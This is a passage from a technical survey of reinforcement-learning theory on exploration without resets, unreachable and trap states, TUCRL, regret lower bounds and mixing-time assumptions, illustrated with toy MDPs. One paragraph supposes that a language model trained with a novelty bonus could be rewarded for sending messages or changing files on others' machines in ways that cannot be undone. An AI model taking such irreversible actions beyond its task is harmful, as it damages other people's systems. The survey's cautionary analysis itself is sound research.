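for some c below 1 and some constant K. A system with high energy therefore tends to lose it, whatever the policy does. They also assume Gaussian noise in every direction at each step, and such noise can in principle carry the system from any state to any other. Together with continuous dynamics, these assumptions give every policy a long-run average cost that doesn't depend on the starting state, so a true trap is impossible. A deep ditch becomes a near-trap, from which the noise will throw the robot out after an expected time that may be longer than the robot lasts.

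Sukhija and colleagues never reset the environment in their experiments, which include a pendulum, a simulated race car and a soft robotic arm. Their agent converged to the optimal average cost in every experiment. But four of the simulated systems can't leave a bounded region, and the cost function in the others draws them back to a target. The results show that an agent can learn without resets in environments where it can recover from mistakes, but they don't test environments where mistakes are irreversible.

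Whether a language model trained with a novelty bonus can do lasting damage to its environment depends on what it can change. If it only writes answers to prompts, each new prompt is a complete restart, so a strange answer does no lasting damage. If it can send messages or change files on other people's machines, the next prompt doesn't undo those actions, and the bonus may reward the model for trying unfamiliar ones.

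A restart also leaves the learner's network unchanged. When Pathak and colleagues moved a trained agent to the third level of *Super Mario Bros*, it covered an average distance of 319. They then trained it further on that level with curiosity as the only reward. The agent couldn't get past a difficult point, its bonus fell to almost nothing, and its policy slowly degenerated until it covered only 97. Thousands of restarts didn't restore the old skill, although a saved copy of the network would have.

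## States that cannot be reached and states that cannot be left (2018 to 2026)

An MDP with no dangerous states can still fail to be communicating if its state space includes states that can't be reached. In *Breakout*, the obvious state space contains every arrangement of bricks, ball and paddle, including a full wall with a hole in the middle, which a player who starts with an unbroken wall can never produce. Fruit and colleagues give this example in their 2018 work on non-communicating MDPs, along with one from Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must climb out of a valley. The state space usually includes every combination of a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. But a car at the left edge can't be moving right, because it would have had to come from further left, where there is no track.

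The taxi benchmark has the same problem. A taxi has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination, and each of the 500 states combines the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. The agent can never reach 100 of these states, such as those in which the passenger is already waiting at the destination, so the diameter is infinite and UCRL2's regret bound gives no guarantee.

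UCRL2 itself also fails, because it assumes that a state it has never visited gives the maximum reward. For example, suppose Home has a safe action worth 0.5 and the "search" action from the Attic example. An agent in the Attic could stay there and collect 1 per step forever, but searching never reaches the Attic. UCRL2 can't rule out a tiny chance that either action leads there. It searches whenever the highest plausible chance for searching is more than twice that for the safe action. Each action's highest plausible chance shrinks like one over the square root of the number of times it has been tried, so the agent ends up taking the safe action about four times as often as it searches. It therefore searches on about a fifth of its steps and loses an average of 0.1 per step forever, compared with always taking the safe action.

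Posterior sampling has a related weakness, because some of its regret bounds depend on the largest bias span of any MDP that the prior allows. Fruit and colleagues give an example with two states, with rewards of 0 and 1, where the agent moves from either state to the other with probability θ. The span is 1/(2θ), so if the prior includes values of θ arbitrarily close to zero, the largest span is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

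### Ignoring transitions that never happen

An agent that planned only with visited states would avoid the useless searching, but it might never discover good states that it could reach. Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL (truncated upper confidence for reinforcement learning), decides separately for each action when to stop treating unobserved outcomes as possible.

Suppose the agent has taken an action n times by step t, with n at least 2, and has never reached some unvisited state. The highest plausible probability that the action leads there is

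(49/3) × ln(2SAt/δ) / (n − 1)

TUCRL replaces this probability with zero if it is below the threshold

(49/3) × ln(2SAt/δ) × √(SA/t)

The common factors cancel, so the agent ignores unvisited states as outcomes of an action once

n − 1 > √(t/(SA))

The threshold is based on a guess that a transition either doesn't exist or isn't extremely rare. The threshold falls as t grows, so the agent reconsiders this guess from time to time.

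In the Attic example with two states and two actions, the agent at step 1,000,000 ignores the Attic if it has searched more than about 500 times. The Attic becomes plausible again once the step number exceeds four times the square of the number of searches, which is at about step 4 million after 1,000 searches and step 16 million after 2,000. In its next episode, the agent then searches until the number of searches has doubled. By step 4 million, the agent has lost about 500 points by searching, compared with about 400,000 for UCRL2.

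Let D_C be the diameter of the communicating set, S_C its number of states, and Γ_C the largest number of possible next states for any action there. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of TUCRL is at most a constant times

D_C × √( Γ_C × S_C × A × T × ln(SAT/δ) ) + D_C² × S³ × A × ln²(SAT/δ)

The first term contains the unreachable states only inside the logarithm.

The difficult part of the proof is to show that the agent stays optimistic even though it sometimes ignores transitions that exist. Suppose it hasn't yet found some reachable state. Then some action in a visited state must lead to unvisited states with probability at least 1/D_C, since otherwise reaching that state would take more than D_C steps on average. Once t is large enough, if the agent had tried this action often enough to start ignoring unvisited outcomes, it would already have seen one. So either the agent has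 found every reachable state and the transitions it ignores are impossible, or it still treats it as possible that some action may lead to an unvisited state with the maximum reward, which makes it optimistic enough. The agent spends at most 2√(S_C × A × T) + 2 × S_C × A steps on actions still below the threshold, so trying them adds regret only of order √T.

### The taxi and the three-state experiment

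In the taxi problem with all 500 states, the regret of UCRL (a version of UCRL2 with tighter confidence intervals) grew linearly, while TUCRL learned to drive the taxi. When Fruit and colleagues removed the 100 unreachable states, the two algorithms did about equally well, with TUCRL slightly worse. SCAL did better than TUCRL because it was given a bound on the bias span.

These results don't test the theorem directly, because the confidence intervals in the taxi problem were a hundredth of the width the theorem requires. With 500 states, six actions and a communicating diameter of 10, the second term of the bound is also 75 billion before constants and logarithms, so the theorem guarantees nothing for at least that many steps.

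The other experiment used the three-state environment in which they had tested SCAL. With the remote state unreachable, SCAL's regret appeared to grow logarithmically. TUCRL's grew like √T, with sudden jumps at longer and longer intervals, whenever the agent again treated the remote state as reachable and spent an episode trying to reach it. When the remote state was reachable but hard to get to, TUCRL did better than UCRL. This was partly luck, since the optimal policy didn't visit the remote state and TUCRL spent less time trying to reach it.

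### Why the search can't stop early

Fruit and colleagues prove that the jumps aren't specific to TUCRL. They use a family of two-state MDPs similar to the version of the Attic example where the agent can stay in the Attic. If *e*, the chance that a search succeeds, is above zero, the optimal gain is 1. If *e* = 0, the highest gain the agent can achieve from Home is 0.5. The learner knows all of this except *e*.

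We might want two things from such a learner:

- for every *e* above zero, its expected regret drops below T/6, and stays there, after a number of steps polynomial in 1/*e*; and
- for *e* = 0, its expected regret eventually grows no faster than some power of ln(T).

No learner can do both. Until it finds the Attic, it sees the same things whatever *e* is. If it doesn't randomise, it therefore makes a fixed number of searches, N, in T steps when none of them succeeds. With *e* = 0, its regret is N/2.

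Let *e* = 1/N. The chance that all N searches fail is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is more than a third if N is at least 10. If they all fail, the learner loses at least 0.5 on every step, so its expected regret is at least T/6. To meet the first condition, N has to grow at least as fast as some fixed power of T. The regret at *e* = 0 grows just as fast, which violates the second condition. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomised learner is a random choice among learners of this kind.

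Suppose a learner makes 10 × ln(T) searches in T steps. Its regret at *e* = 0 is only 5 × ln(T), or 69 points in a million steps. But at *e* = 0.001, it doesn't reach 1,000 searches until about step 10⁴³, and until then the chance that it hasn't found the Attic is more than one in three. A learner that makes √T searches has made 10,000 by step 100 million, and the chance that it still hasn't found the Attic is less than 1 in 20,000. If the Attic can't be reached, the learner loses 5,000 of the 50 million available points by making these searches.

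Fruit and colleagues prefer the second kind of learner, which seems reasonable. SCAL achieves logarithmic regret only because it is given an upper bound H on the span, and it has no such guarantee when *e* lies between zero and 1/H.

### TUCRL still needs a way back from everywhere it can go

Fruit and colleagues write in their abstract that TUCRL can explore efficiently "in any finite Markov Decision Process", but their theorem assumes that the agent starts in the communicating set. For multichain MDPs, they assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Other parts of the MDP may have different optimal gains, but this doesn't matter because the agent never enters them.

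Fruit and colleagues note that the assumption holds in problems with restarts, such as Atari games and the taxi. It doesn't hold in Home and Pit with *e* = 0 if the agent starts at Home, because the agent can reach Pit but can't return. If the agent starts in Pit, the assumption holds, and Home is a state it can't reach.

An agent that runs TUCRL from Home soon takes the risky action, as it would with UCRL2. Once it is in Pit, the truncation rule no longer helps, because the rule ignores only states the agent has never visited, and it has visited Home. Suppose one action in Pit gives a reward of 0.1 and the other gives nothing. TUCRL keeps taking the worse action on a large share of its steps because that action might lead back to Home. The PAC-MDP criterion doesn't allow that many suboptimal steps.

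### Two doors

Wang and Si (2026) show in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* that no algorithm can handle traps as TUCRL handles unreachable states. Their three-state example works like Strehl and Littman's pair of swapped environments. The agent starts in a hall with two untried doors. One leads to a garden that gives a reward of 1 on every step, and the other to a pit that gives 0. The agent can't leave either place. In world 1 the garden is behind the left door, and in world 2 it is behind the right one.

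Let q be the probability that the agent chooses the left door, which is the same in both worlds. The optimal gain from the hall is 1 in both worlds, and the first step gives no reward, so the expected regret after T steps is

world 1: T − (T − 1) × q

world 2: T − (T − 1) × (1 − q)

The expected regrets in the two worlds add up to T + 1 whatever q is, so at least one of them is (T + 1)/2 or more, which is about 500,000 after a million steps. The agent cannot guarantee a lower expected regret than it would get by tossing a fair coin.

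Even if the agent can stay safely in the hall for a reward of 0.5 per step, it still has linear regret in at least one of the two worlds. Each step in the hall adds 0.5 to its regret in both worlds, and each step after it goes through a door adds 1 in one world and nothing in the other. Its regret summed over the two worlds is therefore about T, whether it stays or goes.

The agent can search repeatedly for a state that may be unreachable. Each failed search for the Attic loses only half a point, and enough failures are good evidence that the agent cannot reach it. In the hall, the agent gets only one try, and the wrong door can lose it the whole run's reward. If the pit had an exit, the agent could go back and take the other door. With an exit probability of 0.001, choosing the wrong door would lose it about 1,000 points, however long the run.

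Wang and Si study agents that must do well under the worst of a set of possible models. They say that a policy achieves online RL (reinforcement learning) over such a set if its expected regret divided by T goes to zero in every model, from every starting state and for all rewards between 0 and 1. Any such policy also has the best possible worst-case gain, but no such policy exists for the set containing these two worlds.

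They avoid the problem by assuming that every model in the set is weakly communicating. They then run an existing learning algorithm in periods that double in length, discarding all data at the start of each period. Restarting works in a weakly communicating MDP because the optimal gain is the same wherever the last period left the agent. Without the assumption, the agent could fall into the pit and start the next period in a state where the optimal gain is zero.

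### What other results add

Any algorithm that achieves sublinear regret in environments with traps must break the symmetry between the two worlds or let the agent repeat its choice.

*No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* assumes in its main theorem that the agent can reach the goal from every state, which rules out dead ends. A variant allows dead ends if the agent can return to the start at any time for a cost of J and knows that J is at least the optimal expected cost of reaching the goal from the start. The regret bound is the same, with J in place of the longest expected travel time to the goal. If J = 100, a dead end adds 100 to whatever cost the agent incurs before returning to the start, and the agent can use what it has learned on the next attempt.

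In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) say that it is often unrealistic to assume a known cost limit. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing tasks, such as reaching a goal without first entering a forbidden region. To represent this task, they make the goal and the forbidden states absorbing, so the MDP is never communicating. TUCRL doesn't apply either, because the agent can't return to its starting state from the goal or the forbidden region.

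However, the algorithm returns their agent to the start whenever it enters a forbidden state. Regret is the difference between the best possible probability of success and that of the agent's policy, summed over episodes. A fatal mistake therefore affects only one episode, as with Fiechter's reset button.

Like Roderick and colleagues for ASE, Majumdar and colleagues assume that the agent knows a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. The agent can therefore stop looking for an unseen transition after enough tries, whereas TUCRL has to keep revising its estimate of which transitions are impossible. Earlier work had shown that without such knowledge, no algorithm can have a PAC guarantee for all tasks that LTL can express.

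*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) lets the agent ask a mentor what to do. In the hall, the mentor's answer depends on which world the agent is in, so the two-door argument no longer applies. Both the agent's regret in multichain MDPs and the number of questions it asks are sublinear. The proof first bounds a measure of catastrophic error over the whole run and then shows that ordinary regret is at most T + 1 times this measure. The catastrophic error has to shrink as the run gets longer, because a single catastrophic mistake can lose the agent up to T points.

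Up to constants and logarithms, the resulting regret bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension of the state space. For n = 1 this is T^(3/4), or about 32,000 after a million steps. For n = 10 it is about 530,000, so in high dimensions the guarantee is only slightly better than linear.

In constrained problems, the agent maximises reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. Many algorithms add a weighted penalty for cost to the objective and adjust the weight as they learn. This relies on strong duality, meaning that with the right weight, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the original. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves strong duality for weakly communicating MDPs, using a stationary policy with a single recurrent class. The paper leaves the multichain case open because such a policy may not exist there. In the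 two-door example, the garden and the pit are separate recurrent classes under every policy.

### When the learner can sample any state

Some guarantees cover general MDPs, including those with traps, without requiring a mentor or prior knowledge of what is dangerous. They assume a generative model, a simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state any number of times. This is more powerful than a reset button because the learner doesn't have to travel from the start to the state it wants to test. In the hall, it can try each door once, look at the rewards on the other side, and choose correctly.

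*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (2024) finds how many samples a learner needs to output a policy whose gain is within ε of optimal from every starting state. For weakly communicating MDPs, the number is of order SAH/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where H is the span of the optimal bias. For general MDPs, it is of order SA(B + H)/ε², where B is the transient time, the longest expected time that any policy takes to reach one of its recurrent classes.

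The table applies these bounds to Home and Pit with ε = 0.01. It omits constants and logarithms and counts only deterministic policies for B. The last row uses the general bound, and the other rows use the bound for weakly communicating MDPs.

| *e* | Span H | Transient time B | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 1,000 | 20,000,000 |
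| 0 | 0 | 1 | 40,000 |

The bound is lowest when Pit is a real trap. A policy that takes the risky action settles in Pit after one step, and visiting Pit does the learner no harm because the simulator can return it to Home after every sample. As with Fiechter's learner, only the final policy is evaluated.

The extra term B comes from states where the agent can spend many steps before it ends up somewhere it cannot leave. Suppose the hall had a slow conveyor belt instead of doors, and on each step the agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving it for either the garden or the pit. Only one sample in 1,000 would show where the belt leads. To estimate the odds to within 0.01, the learner would need about 10,000 such outcomes, or 10 million samples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses a similar construction to prove that, in constrained problems,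 the number of samples must grow in proportion to B.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) extends this line of work to methods that improve a policy through many small adjustments. The learner must identify the states in each recurrent class of its current policy. It simulates the policy until it is fairly sure that it has entered a recurrent class, then records the states it visits until it has probably seen the whole class. The number of simulated steps is proportional to the policy's cover time, which is roughly how long it takes to visit every state in the class. If the policy visits one of these states only once in a billion steps, the learner needs at least about a billion steps to find all the states in that class.

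## Mixing-time assumptions in average-reward and policy-gradient theory (1997 to 2026)

Most theorems about policy-gradient methods assume that every policy has only one recurrent class and that the agent settles into it quickly from any starting state. This is a stronger assumption than finite diameter, and the proofs use it differently. In the analysis of UCRL2, the agent's ability to return to any state limits how much reward it can lose by acting on a wrong belief. In policy-gradient proofs, the assumption ensures that one long run gives representative data about the policy the agent is following, even if the run began with a mistake.

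### Uniform ergodicity

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Ortner (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration*, calls an MDP uniformly ergodic if every stationary policy has a stationary distribution μ and constants L and ρ, with ρ below 1, such that for every n

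max over starting states s of distance(state distribution after n steps from s, μ) ≤ L × ρ^n

The mixing time of a policy is the first n at which the left-hand side is at most 1/4, and t_mix is the largest mixing time of any policy. t_mix doesn't depend on rewards, unlike the epsilon-return mixing time of Kearns and Singh. After k × t_mix steps, the distance is at most 2^(−k).

In Home and Pit with *e* = 0.001, the policy that always takes the risky action mixes in one step, because the agent is almost always in Pit. The safe policy, which is optimal, takes 1,386 steps to mix, by which time an agent that started in Pit has a 75% chance of having left. The safe policy therefore determines t_mix.

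Some papers assume more. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) requires any two distributions to move closer together by a fixed factor on every single step, under every policy. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state without a fixed cycle. To get an explicit mixing time, it gives a sufficient condition called minorization, which requires a number α above zero and a distribution ν such that

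P(s'|s, a) ≥ α × ν(s') for all s, a and s'

If every action in the two-room example has at least a one in ten chance of staying in the current room and at least a one in ten chance of moving to the other, this condition holds with α = 0.2 and ν split evenly between the rooms. The distance then shrinks by at least a fifth per step, so t_mix is at most 7. The Home and Pit example fails both one-step conditions even at *e* = 0.5, because the safe action never leads to Pit and the risky action never keeps the agent in Home.

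### Regret bounds that use it

Burnetas and Katehakis proved a lower bound on regret in 1997 for MDPs in which every policy reaches every state. Pesquerel and Maillard (2022), in *IMED-RL*, restate it for any learner that takes suboptimal actions less often than every positive power of T. In the long run, its regret divided by log(T) is at least

Σ Δ(s, a) / K(s, a)

Here Δ(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once in state s and playing optimally afterwards. K(s, a) is the average evidence one try gives against the closest alternative in which the action would be better than the optimal one. The sum covers all suboptimal actions for which such an alternative exists. If an action has Δ = 2 and K = 0.01, the agent has to try it about 100 × log(T) times. Over a million steps, that is about 1,400 tries and a loss of about 2,800.

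The formula can treat each action separately because the agent doesn't need to plan how to reach a state to try an action there. Pesquerel and Maillard's algorithm relies on the same fact. In each state it visits, the agent takes the action with the lowest value of N × K + log(N), where N is the number of times it has tried the action so far and K is estimated from the data. The algorithm never sends the agent anywhere to collect information, yet its regret matches the lower bound as T grows.

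Ortner's bound holds for all uniformly ergodic MDPs of a given size and mixing time. His algorithm, OSP (optimistic sample path), evaluates whole policies. For each deterministic policy, it strings together past observations into a path that the policy could have produced, using each observation at most once. It adds a bonus to the average reward on that path and follows the policy with the highest total. The bonus comes from an inequality for Markov chains. If n is the length of the path, the probability that its average reward differs from the policy's gain by ε or more is at most

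2 × exp( −2ε²n / (9 t_mix) )

when the rewards are known. For independent samples the factor 9 t_mix would be missing, so n steps are worth about n/(9 t_mix) independent samples. With *e* = 0.001, one independent sample takes about 12,500 steps.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of OSP is at most

10 × log(16T²/δ) × √(t_mix × SAT)

Apart from the logarithm, this is the best possible order in these four quantities. For Home and Pit with *e* = 0.001, the factor multiplying √T is about 74, against 2,828 for UCRL2. However, the theorem applies only if T is at least

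S³A × ( 152 × t_mix × log(16T²/δ) / μ_min² )²

where μ_min is the smallest positive stationary probability of any state under any policy. The always-risky policy spends one step in 1,001 at Home, so this condition holds only after about 10²⁸ steps. UCRL2's much looser bound becomes informative after 2.7 × 10¹¹.

OSP also has to evaluate every deterministic policy, which Ortner acknowledges is impractical. It needs t_mix or an upper bound on it as input. He suggests that an agent could guess log(T), but this introduces a constant that is exponential in t_mix. With a mixing time of 1,386, the guess is too low until T reaches about 10⁶⁰².

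### Gradients from a single run

A policy-gradient method gives its policy adjustable parameters θ and repeatedly changes them in the direction that increases the gain J. The policy gradient theorem states this direction as

∇J(θ) = Σ over s of μ(s) × Σ over a of Q(s, a) × ∇π(a|s)

where μ is the stationary distribution of the current policy π, and Q(s, a) is the expected total of reward minus gain after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. An actor-critic method learns two things at once, a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the values (the critic).

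The theorem weights states by the stationary distribution, but an agent on a single run sees only the states it visits. Early finite-time proofs assumed that the actor's samples were independent. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this assumption unrealistic in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*. Their algorithm follows a single path and updates both actor and critic on every step, changing the actor more slowly. They prove that it finds a policy with ‖∇J‖² ≤ ε after on the order of ε^(−2.5) samples, up to logarithmic factors.

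On such a path, the current state depends on earlier states, which also influenced the current parameters, so the gradient estimates are biased. *Finite-time analysis of single-timescale actor-critic* (2022) handles this bias at each step t with an auxiliary Markov chain in which the agent stopped changing its policy τ steps earlier. The proof compares three distributions: the real one at step t, the one in the auxiliary chain at step t, and the stationary distribution of the frozen policy.

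The last two differ by at most L × ρ^τ, by uniform ergodicity. The first two differ only because the real policy kept changing. If an update with step size α changes the action probabilities by at most cα, then k steps after the freeze they differ by at most ckα. Adding this up over τ steps gives at most cατ². If no gradient sample is larger than G, the bias is therefore at most of order

G × ( L × ρ^τ + c × α × τ² )

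Up to constants, the second term also covers the difference between the stationary distributions of the frozen and current policies. Setting τ = ln(1/α)/ln(1/ρ) reduces ρ^τ to α. Because this τ grows only logarithmically as α shrinks, the bias shrinks almost in proportion to the step size. If the distance fell like 1/τ rather than geometrically, the best choice of τ would leave a bias of order α^(1/3).

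For the safe policy at *e* = 0.001, ρ is 0.999. With α = 10⁻⁶, τ is about 13,800 and ατ² is 190, so the bound is useless. With α = 10⁻¹⁰, ατ² drops to about 0.05. An agent that doesn't know ρ can't tell which step size it needs. G also depends on mixing, because the advantage of one action over the policy's average can be of order t_mix. *A Sharper Global Convergence Analysis for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this fact to bound the gradient.

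If a chain has more than one recurrent class, a long run may give the wrong estimate of a policy's gain. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that the average reward converges to the same value in every run if the chain has one recurrent class and no fixed cycle. In the hall with one-way doors to a garden and a pit, a policy that chooses a door by coin toss has an expected gain of 0.5, but each run averages either 1 or 0.

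### The gradient in Home and Pit

Suppose the policy takes the risky action at Home with probability p. In the long run, the agent falls into Pit as often as it leaves, so it spends a share *e*/(p + *e*) of its time at Home. The gain and its slope are

J(p) = 0.5 × (1 − p) × *e*/(p + *e*)

dJ/dp = −0.5 × *e* × (1 + *e*)/(p + *e*)²

The table shows the values for *e* = 0.001.

| p | Share of steps at Home | Gain | Slope | Mixing time |
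|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.0005 | −0.002 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.0045 | −0.049 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.045 | −4.1 | 117 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 0.25 | −125 | 347 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.5 | −500.5 | 1,386 |

At p = 0.1, the agent earns less than 1% of the optimal gain, and a small change in p hardly changes the gain. The safe action is better than the risky one by about 5 points, but the agent is at Home on only one step in 101, so that difference has a weight of only about 0.01 in the policy gradient theorem. The slope approaches 500.5, the total reward lost in one trip into Pit, only near p = 0. Poor policies also mix fastest, so a short mixing time does not show that the agent is doing well.

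A guarantee of a small gradient is therefore weak here. Policies often have an unrestricted parameter x, which a logistic function converts into the probability p. The slope with respect to x is the slope in the table times p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the square of this slope is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so a policy that earns a thousandth of the optimum meets the guarantee for ε = 10⁻⁶. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the agent would get from p = 0.5 to p = 0.001 in about 2,000 updates, but in practice it has to estimate a tiny slope from occasional visits to Home.

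At *e* = 0, every policy with p above zero eventually falls into Pit and has a gain of 0, while the policy with p = 0 earns 0.5 from Home. The gradient is therefore zero at every p above zero, so even computing it exactly doesn't show which way to change p. A policy with p equal to one in a million would keep the agent at Home for a million steps on average, but its gain is still 0, the same as with p = 0.5.

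Uniform ergodicity over all policies fails here. Each policy with p above zero has a single recurrent class, Pit, and converges to it geometrically, since the chance of still being at Home after n steps is (1 − p)^n. But the mixing time grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no single ρ works for all these policies. At p = 0 there are two recurrent classes and no unique stationary distribution. The stronger requirement that every policy keeps visiting every state fails for all p, because an agent in Pit never returns to Home.

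A designer could restore uniform convergence by allowing only policies with p of at least 0.05. The largest mixing time would then be 28 steps, even with *e* = 0. A theorem that doesn't require visits to every state could apply. Its comparison with the best allowed policy would be correct, but every allowed policy has zero gain.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* removes the single-class assumption from the policy gradient theorem. It adds a term that weights each transient state by its expected number of visits and compares actions by the gain they lead to. In the hall example, a policy that chooses the garden door with probability q has gain q, and following the gradient correctly increases q.

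In Home and Pit with *e* = 0, the new term is also zero, because both actions at Home lead to a gain of 0 under any policy that will eventually take the risky one. The gain can jump where an action's probability reaches zero, so the paper compares its algorithm only with policies that give every action a positive probability. Those policies all have a gain of 0 here, so an agent that earns nothing counts as optimal. The exact gradient works for the irreversible choice in the hall, but not at Home, where the agent must never take the risky action.

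### Doing without a known mixing time

The actor-critic proofs before 2023 generally needed L and ρ to set the step size. Suttle, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Exponentially Fast Mixing in Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator. The agent draws a random level j, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on. It follows its policy for 2^j steps, and if 2^j is no higher than a chosen cap it uses the estimate

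first sample + 2^j × (average of all 2^j samples − average of the first 2^(j−1))

The factor 2^j cancels the probability of drawing level j, so in expectation the differences between successive averages add up and leave only the longest average. If 2^j exceeds the cap, the agent uses just the first sample. With a cap of 1,024, the estimate therefore has the same bias as an average over 1,024 steps but requires only about 10 steps on average.

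The saving increases variance, because rare long runs get large weights. Suttle and colleagues' sample complexity is of order t_mix²/ε², where t_mix is the largest mixing time among the policies the agent uses. Their main advance is that the agent no longer has to know the mixing rate. They also say their method does not assume exponentially fast mixing, but in a finite MDP any policy with a finite mixing time already mixes exponentially fast, since its distance from the stationary distribution at least halves every t_mix steps. *Towards Global Optimality for Practical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same approach to study convergence to a globally optimal policy instead of a point with a small gradient.

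Regret bounds for policy gradient methods with general parameterization relied on ergodicity for longer. *Regret Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithm* (2023) and *Order-Optimal Regret with Novel Policy Gradient Approaches in Infinite-Horizon Average Reward MDPs* (2024) both assume an ergodic MDP, which makes the mixing time and the time to reach any state finite. The first proves a regret bound of order T^(3/4), and the second proves one of order √T.

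In *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach*, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025) prove a regret bound of order √T for unichain MDPs, apart from errors due to the limits of the function approximation. A unichain MDP can contain cycles, in which case the state distribution may never converge. For example, an agent that alternates between two rooms is in the first room on every even step, but the fraction of time it has spent in each room approaches one half. They prove that the state distribution averaged over t steps is always within C/t of the stationary distribution, where C is a constant. They therefore average over batches of about √T steps, which makes the bias small enough without geometric mixing.

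The constant C is the sum of two expected travel times, each taken over the worst policy. One is the time to enter the recurrent class, and the other is the time to reach a state drawn from the stationary distribution. In Home and Pit both are 1/*e*, so C is 2,000 at *e* = 0.001. The regret bound contains C² times the second travel time, which is 4 × 10⁹. Even ignoring its other constants, the bound doesn't drop below T until about 10¹⁹ steps.

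*Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) compares the conditions used in earlier work. Ergodic MDPs satisfy uniform mixing, while unichain MDPs may not. In a weakly communicating MDP, a policy's gain can depend on the starting state.

### Ergodic and weakly communicating constraints

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) covers both ergodic and weakly communicating MDPs. For each class, it gives bounds on regret and on the total cost above the agent's limit.

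In the ergodic case, the agent keeps each policy for an episode and estimates its values from intervals of N = 4 × t_mix × log₂(T) steps. For each state, it finds intervals that begin there and sums the rewards, minus a weighted cost, over each one. By the end of an interval, the influence of the starting state has shrunk to about 1/T⁴, so the total is almost exactly N times the policy's average plus that state's bias. A gap of at least N steps between intervals makes them nearly independent. To estimate its average cost, the agent also discards the first N steps of each episode.

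An episode must be long enough for the agent to visit every state, so its length is also proportional to the hitting time, which Chen and colleagues define as one over the smallest stationary probability of any state under any policy. If the mixing and hitting times are both 10 and T is a billion, each interval has about 1,200 steps and each episode about 1.4 million. Regret is of order √T and the total excess cost stays bounded as T grows, but the algorithm requires both times as inputs.

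This method doesn't carry over to weakly communicating MDPs, because a bad policy can have an arbitrarily large bias span even if the optimal span is small. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and the agent can always stay or cross. A policy that stays in the good room and leaves the bad one with probability q at each step has a span of 1/q. The optimal policy's span and the diameter are both 1, but no single interval length is long enough to evaluate every policy. Chen and colleagues report that two earlier papers appear to be wrong because they didn't address how to control the span.

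They instead divide the run into short episodes and plan for each as if it were a separate task with a fixed end. With two states, two actions and a billion steps, an episode has 500 steps. With this method, regret and excess cost are both of order T^(2/3). Limiting the span during planning reduces both to order √T, but nobody knows how to solve that planning problem efficiently.

### The case for assuming ergodicity

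Pesquerel and Maillard defend the ergodicity assumption as a way to get exact results. When they wrote, explicit lower bounds for individual MDPs existed only in the ergodic case, and they expected a sharp result for that case to help with the communicating case. Boone and Maillard's later lower bound for communicating MDPs supports this strategy. Pesquerel and Maillard's algorithm, IMED-RL, also performed competitively in experiments on MDPs that were communicating but not ergodic.

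They add that in a communicating MDP it's enough to require policies to give every action some minimum probability. But this can greatly reduce the gain. If the agent in Home and Pit must take each action at least 5% of the time, its gain at *e* = 0.001 is at most 0.009, less than 2% of the optimum.

Training with restarts better justifies the mixing-time assumption. If the environment returns the agent to a fixed starting distribution with probability α on every step, then P(s'|s, a) is at least α times the starting probability of s', which is the minorization condition. With α = 0.01, t_mix is at most 138, whatever traps the environment contains. For proofs that also need every policy to visit every state, the starting distribution must cover every state.

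The theorems then apply to the environment with restarts, and the best policy there may be a bad one without restarts. Suppose a 100-step corridor leads from Home to a Pit with no exit and no reward, and each step in the corridor gives a reward of 1. With a 1% chance of a restart per step, an agent that always enters the corridor collects about 63 points on average between restarts, compared with 50 for staying at Home. The corridor policy's gain is 0.63 in training but would be zero if the restarts stopped.

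## Optimism and the search for unknown, possibly fatal states (2019 to 2026)

An agent that runs without restarts has to decide whether to try actions it has never taken. UCRL2 and R-max are optimistic, meaning that they treat an untried action as if it led to the best outcome the data allow. The usual argument for optimism is that the agent either gets the high reward it expected or finds out that its guess was wrong, corrects its model and chooses better next time.

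But learning from a mistake helps only if the agent can try again. An agent that falls into Pit with *e* = 0 learns where the risky action leads, but it never faces that choice again. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, object that optimism "effectively assumes that early mistakes can be offset" by later gains.

Caution also has a drawback, because an agent that never tries an unfamiliar action may never find a much better option nearby. Optimism avoids this, and it doesn't require anyone to specify in advance how likely each outcome is.

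### Five rules for an untried action

Suppose *e* = 0 and the agent doesn't know whether the risky action leads to Pit or to a Garden that gives a reward of 1 on every step. The action itself gives no reward, and the agent can't leave either place. The agent's prior probability of the Garden is q. It learns nothing about where the risky action leads by playing safe, so the probability stays at q until it takes that action.

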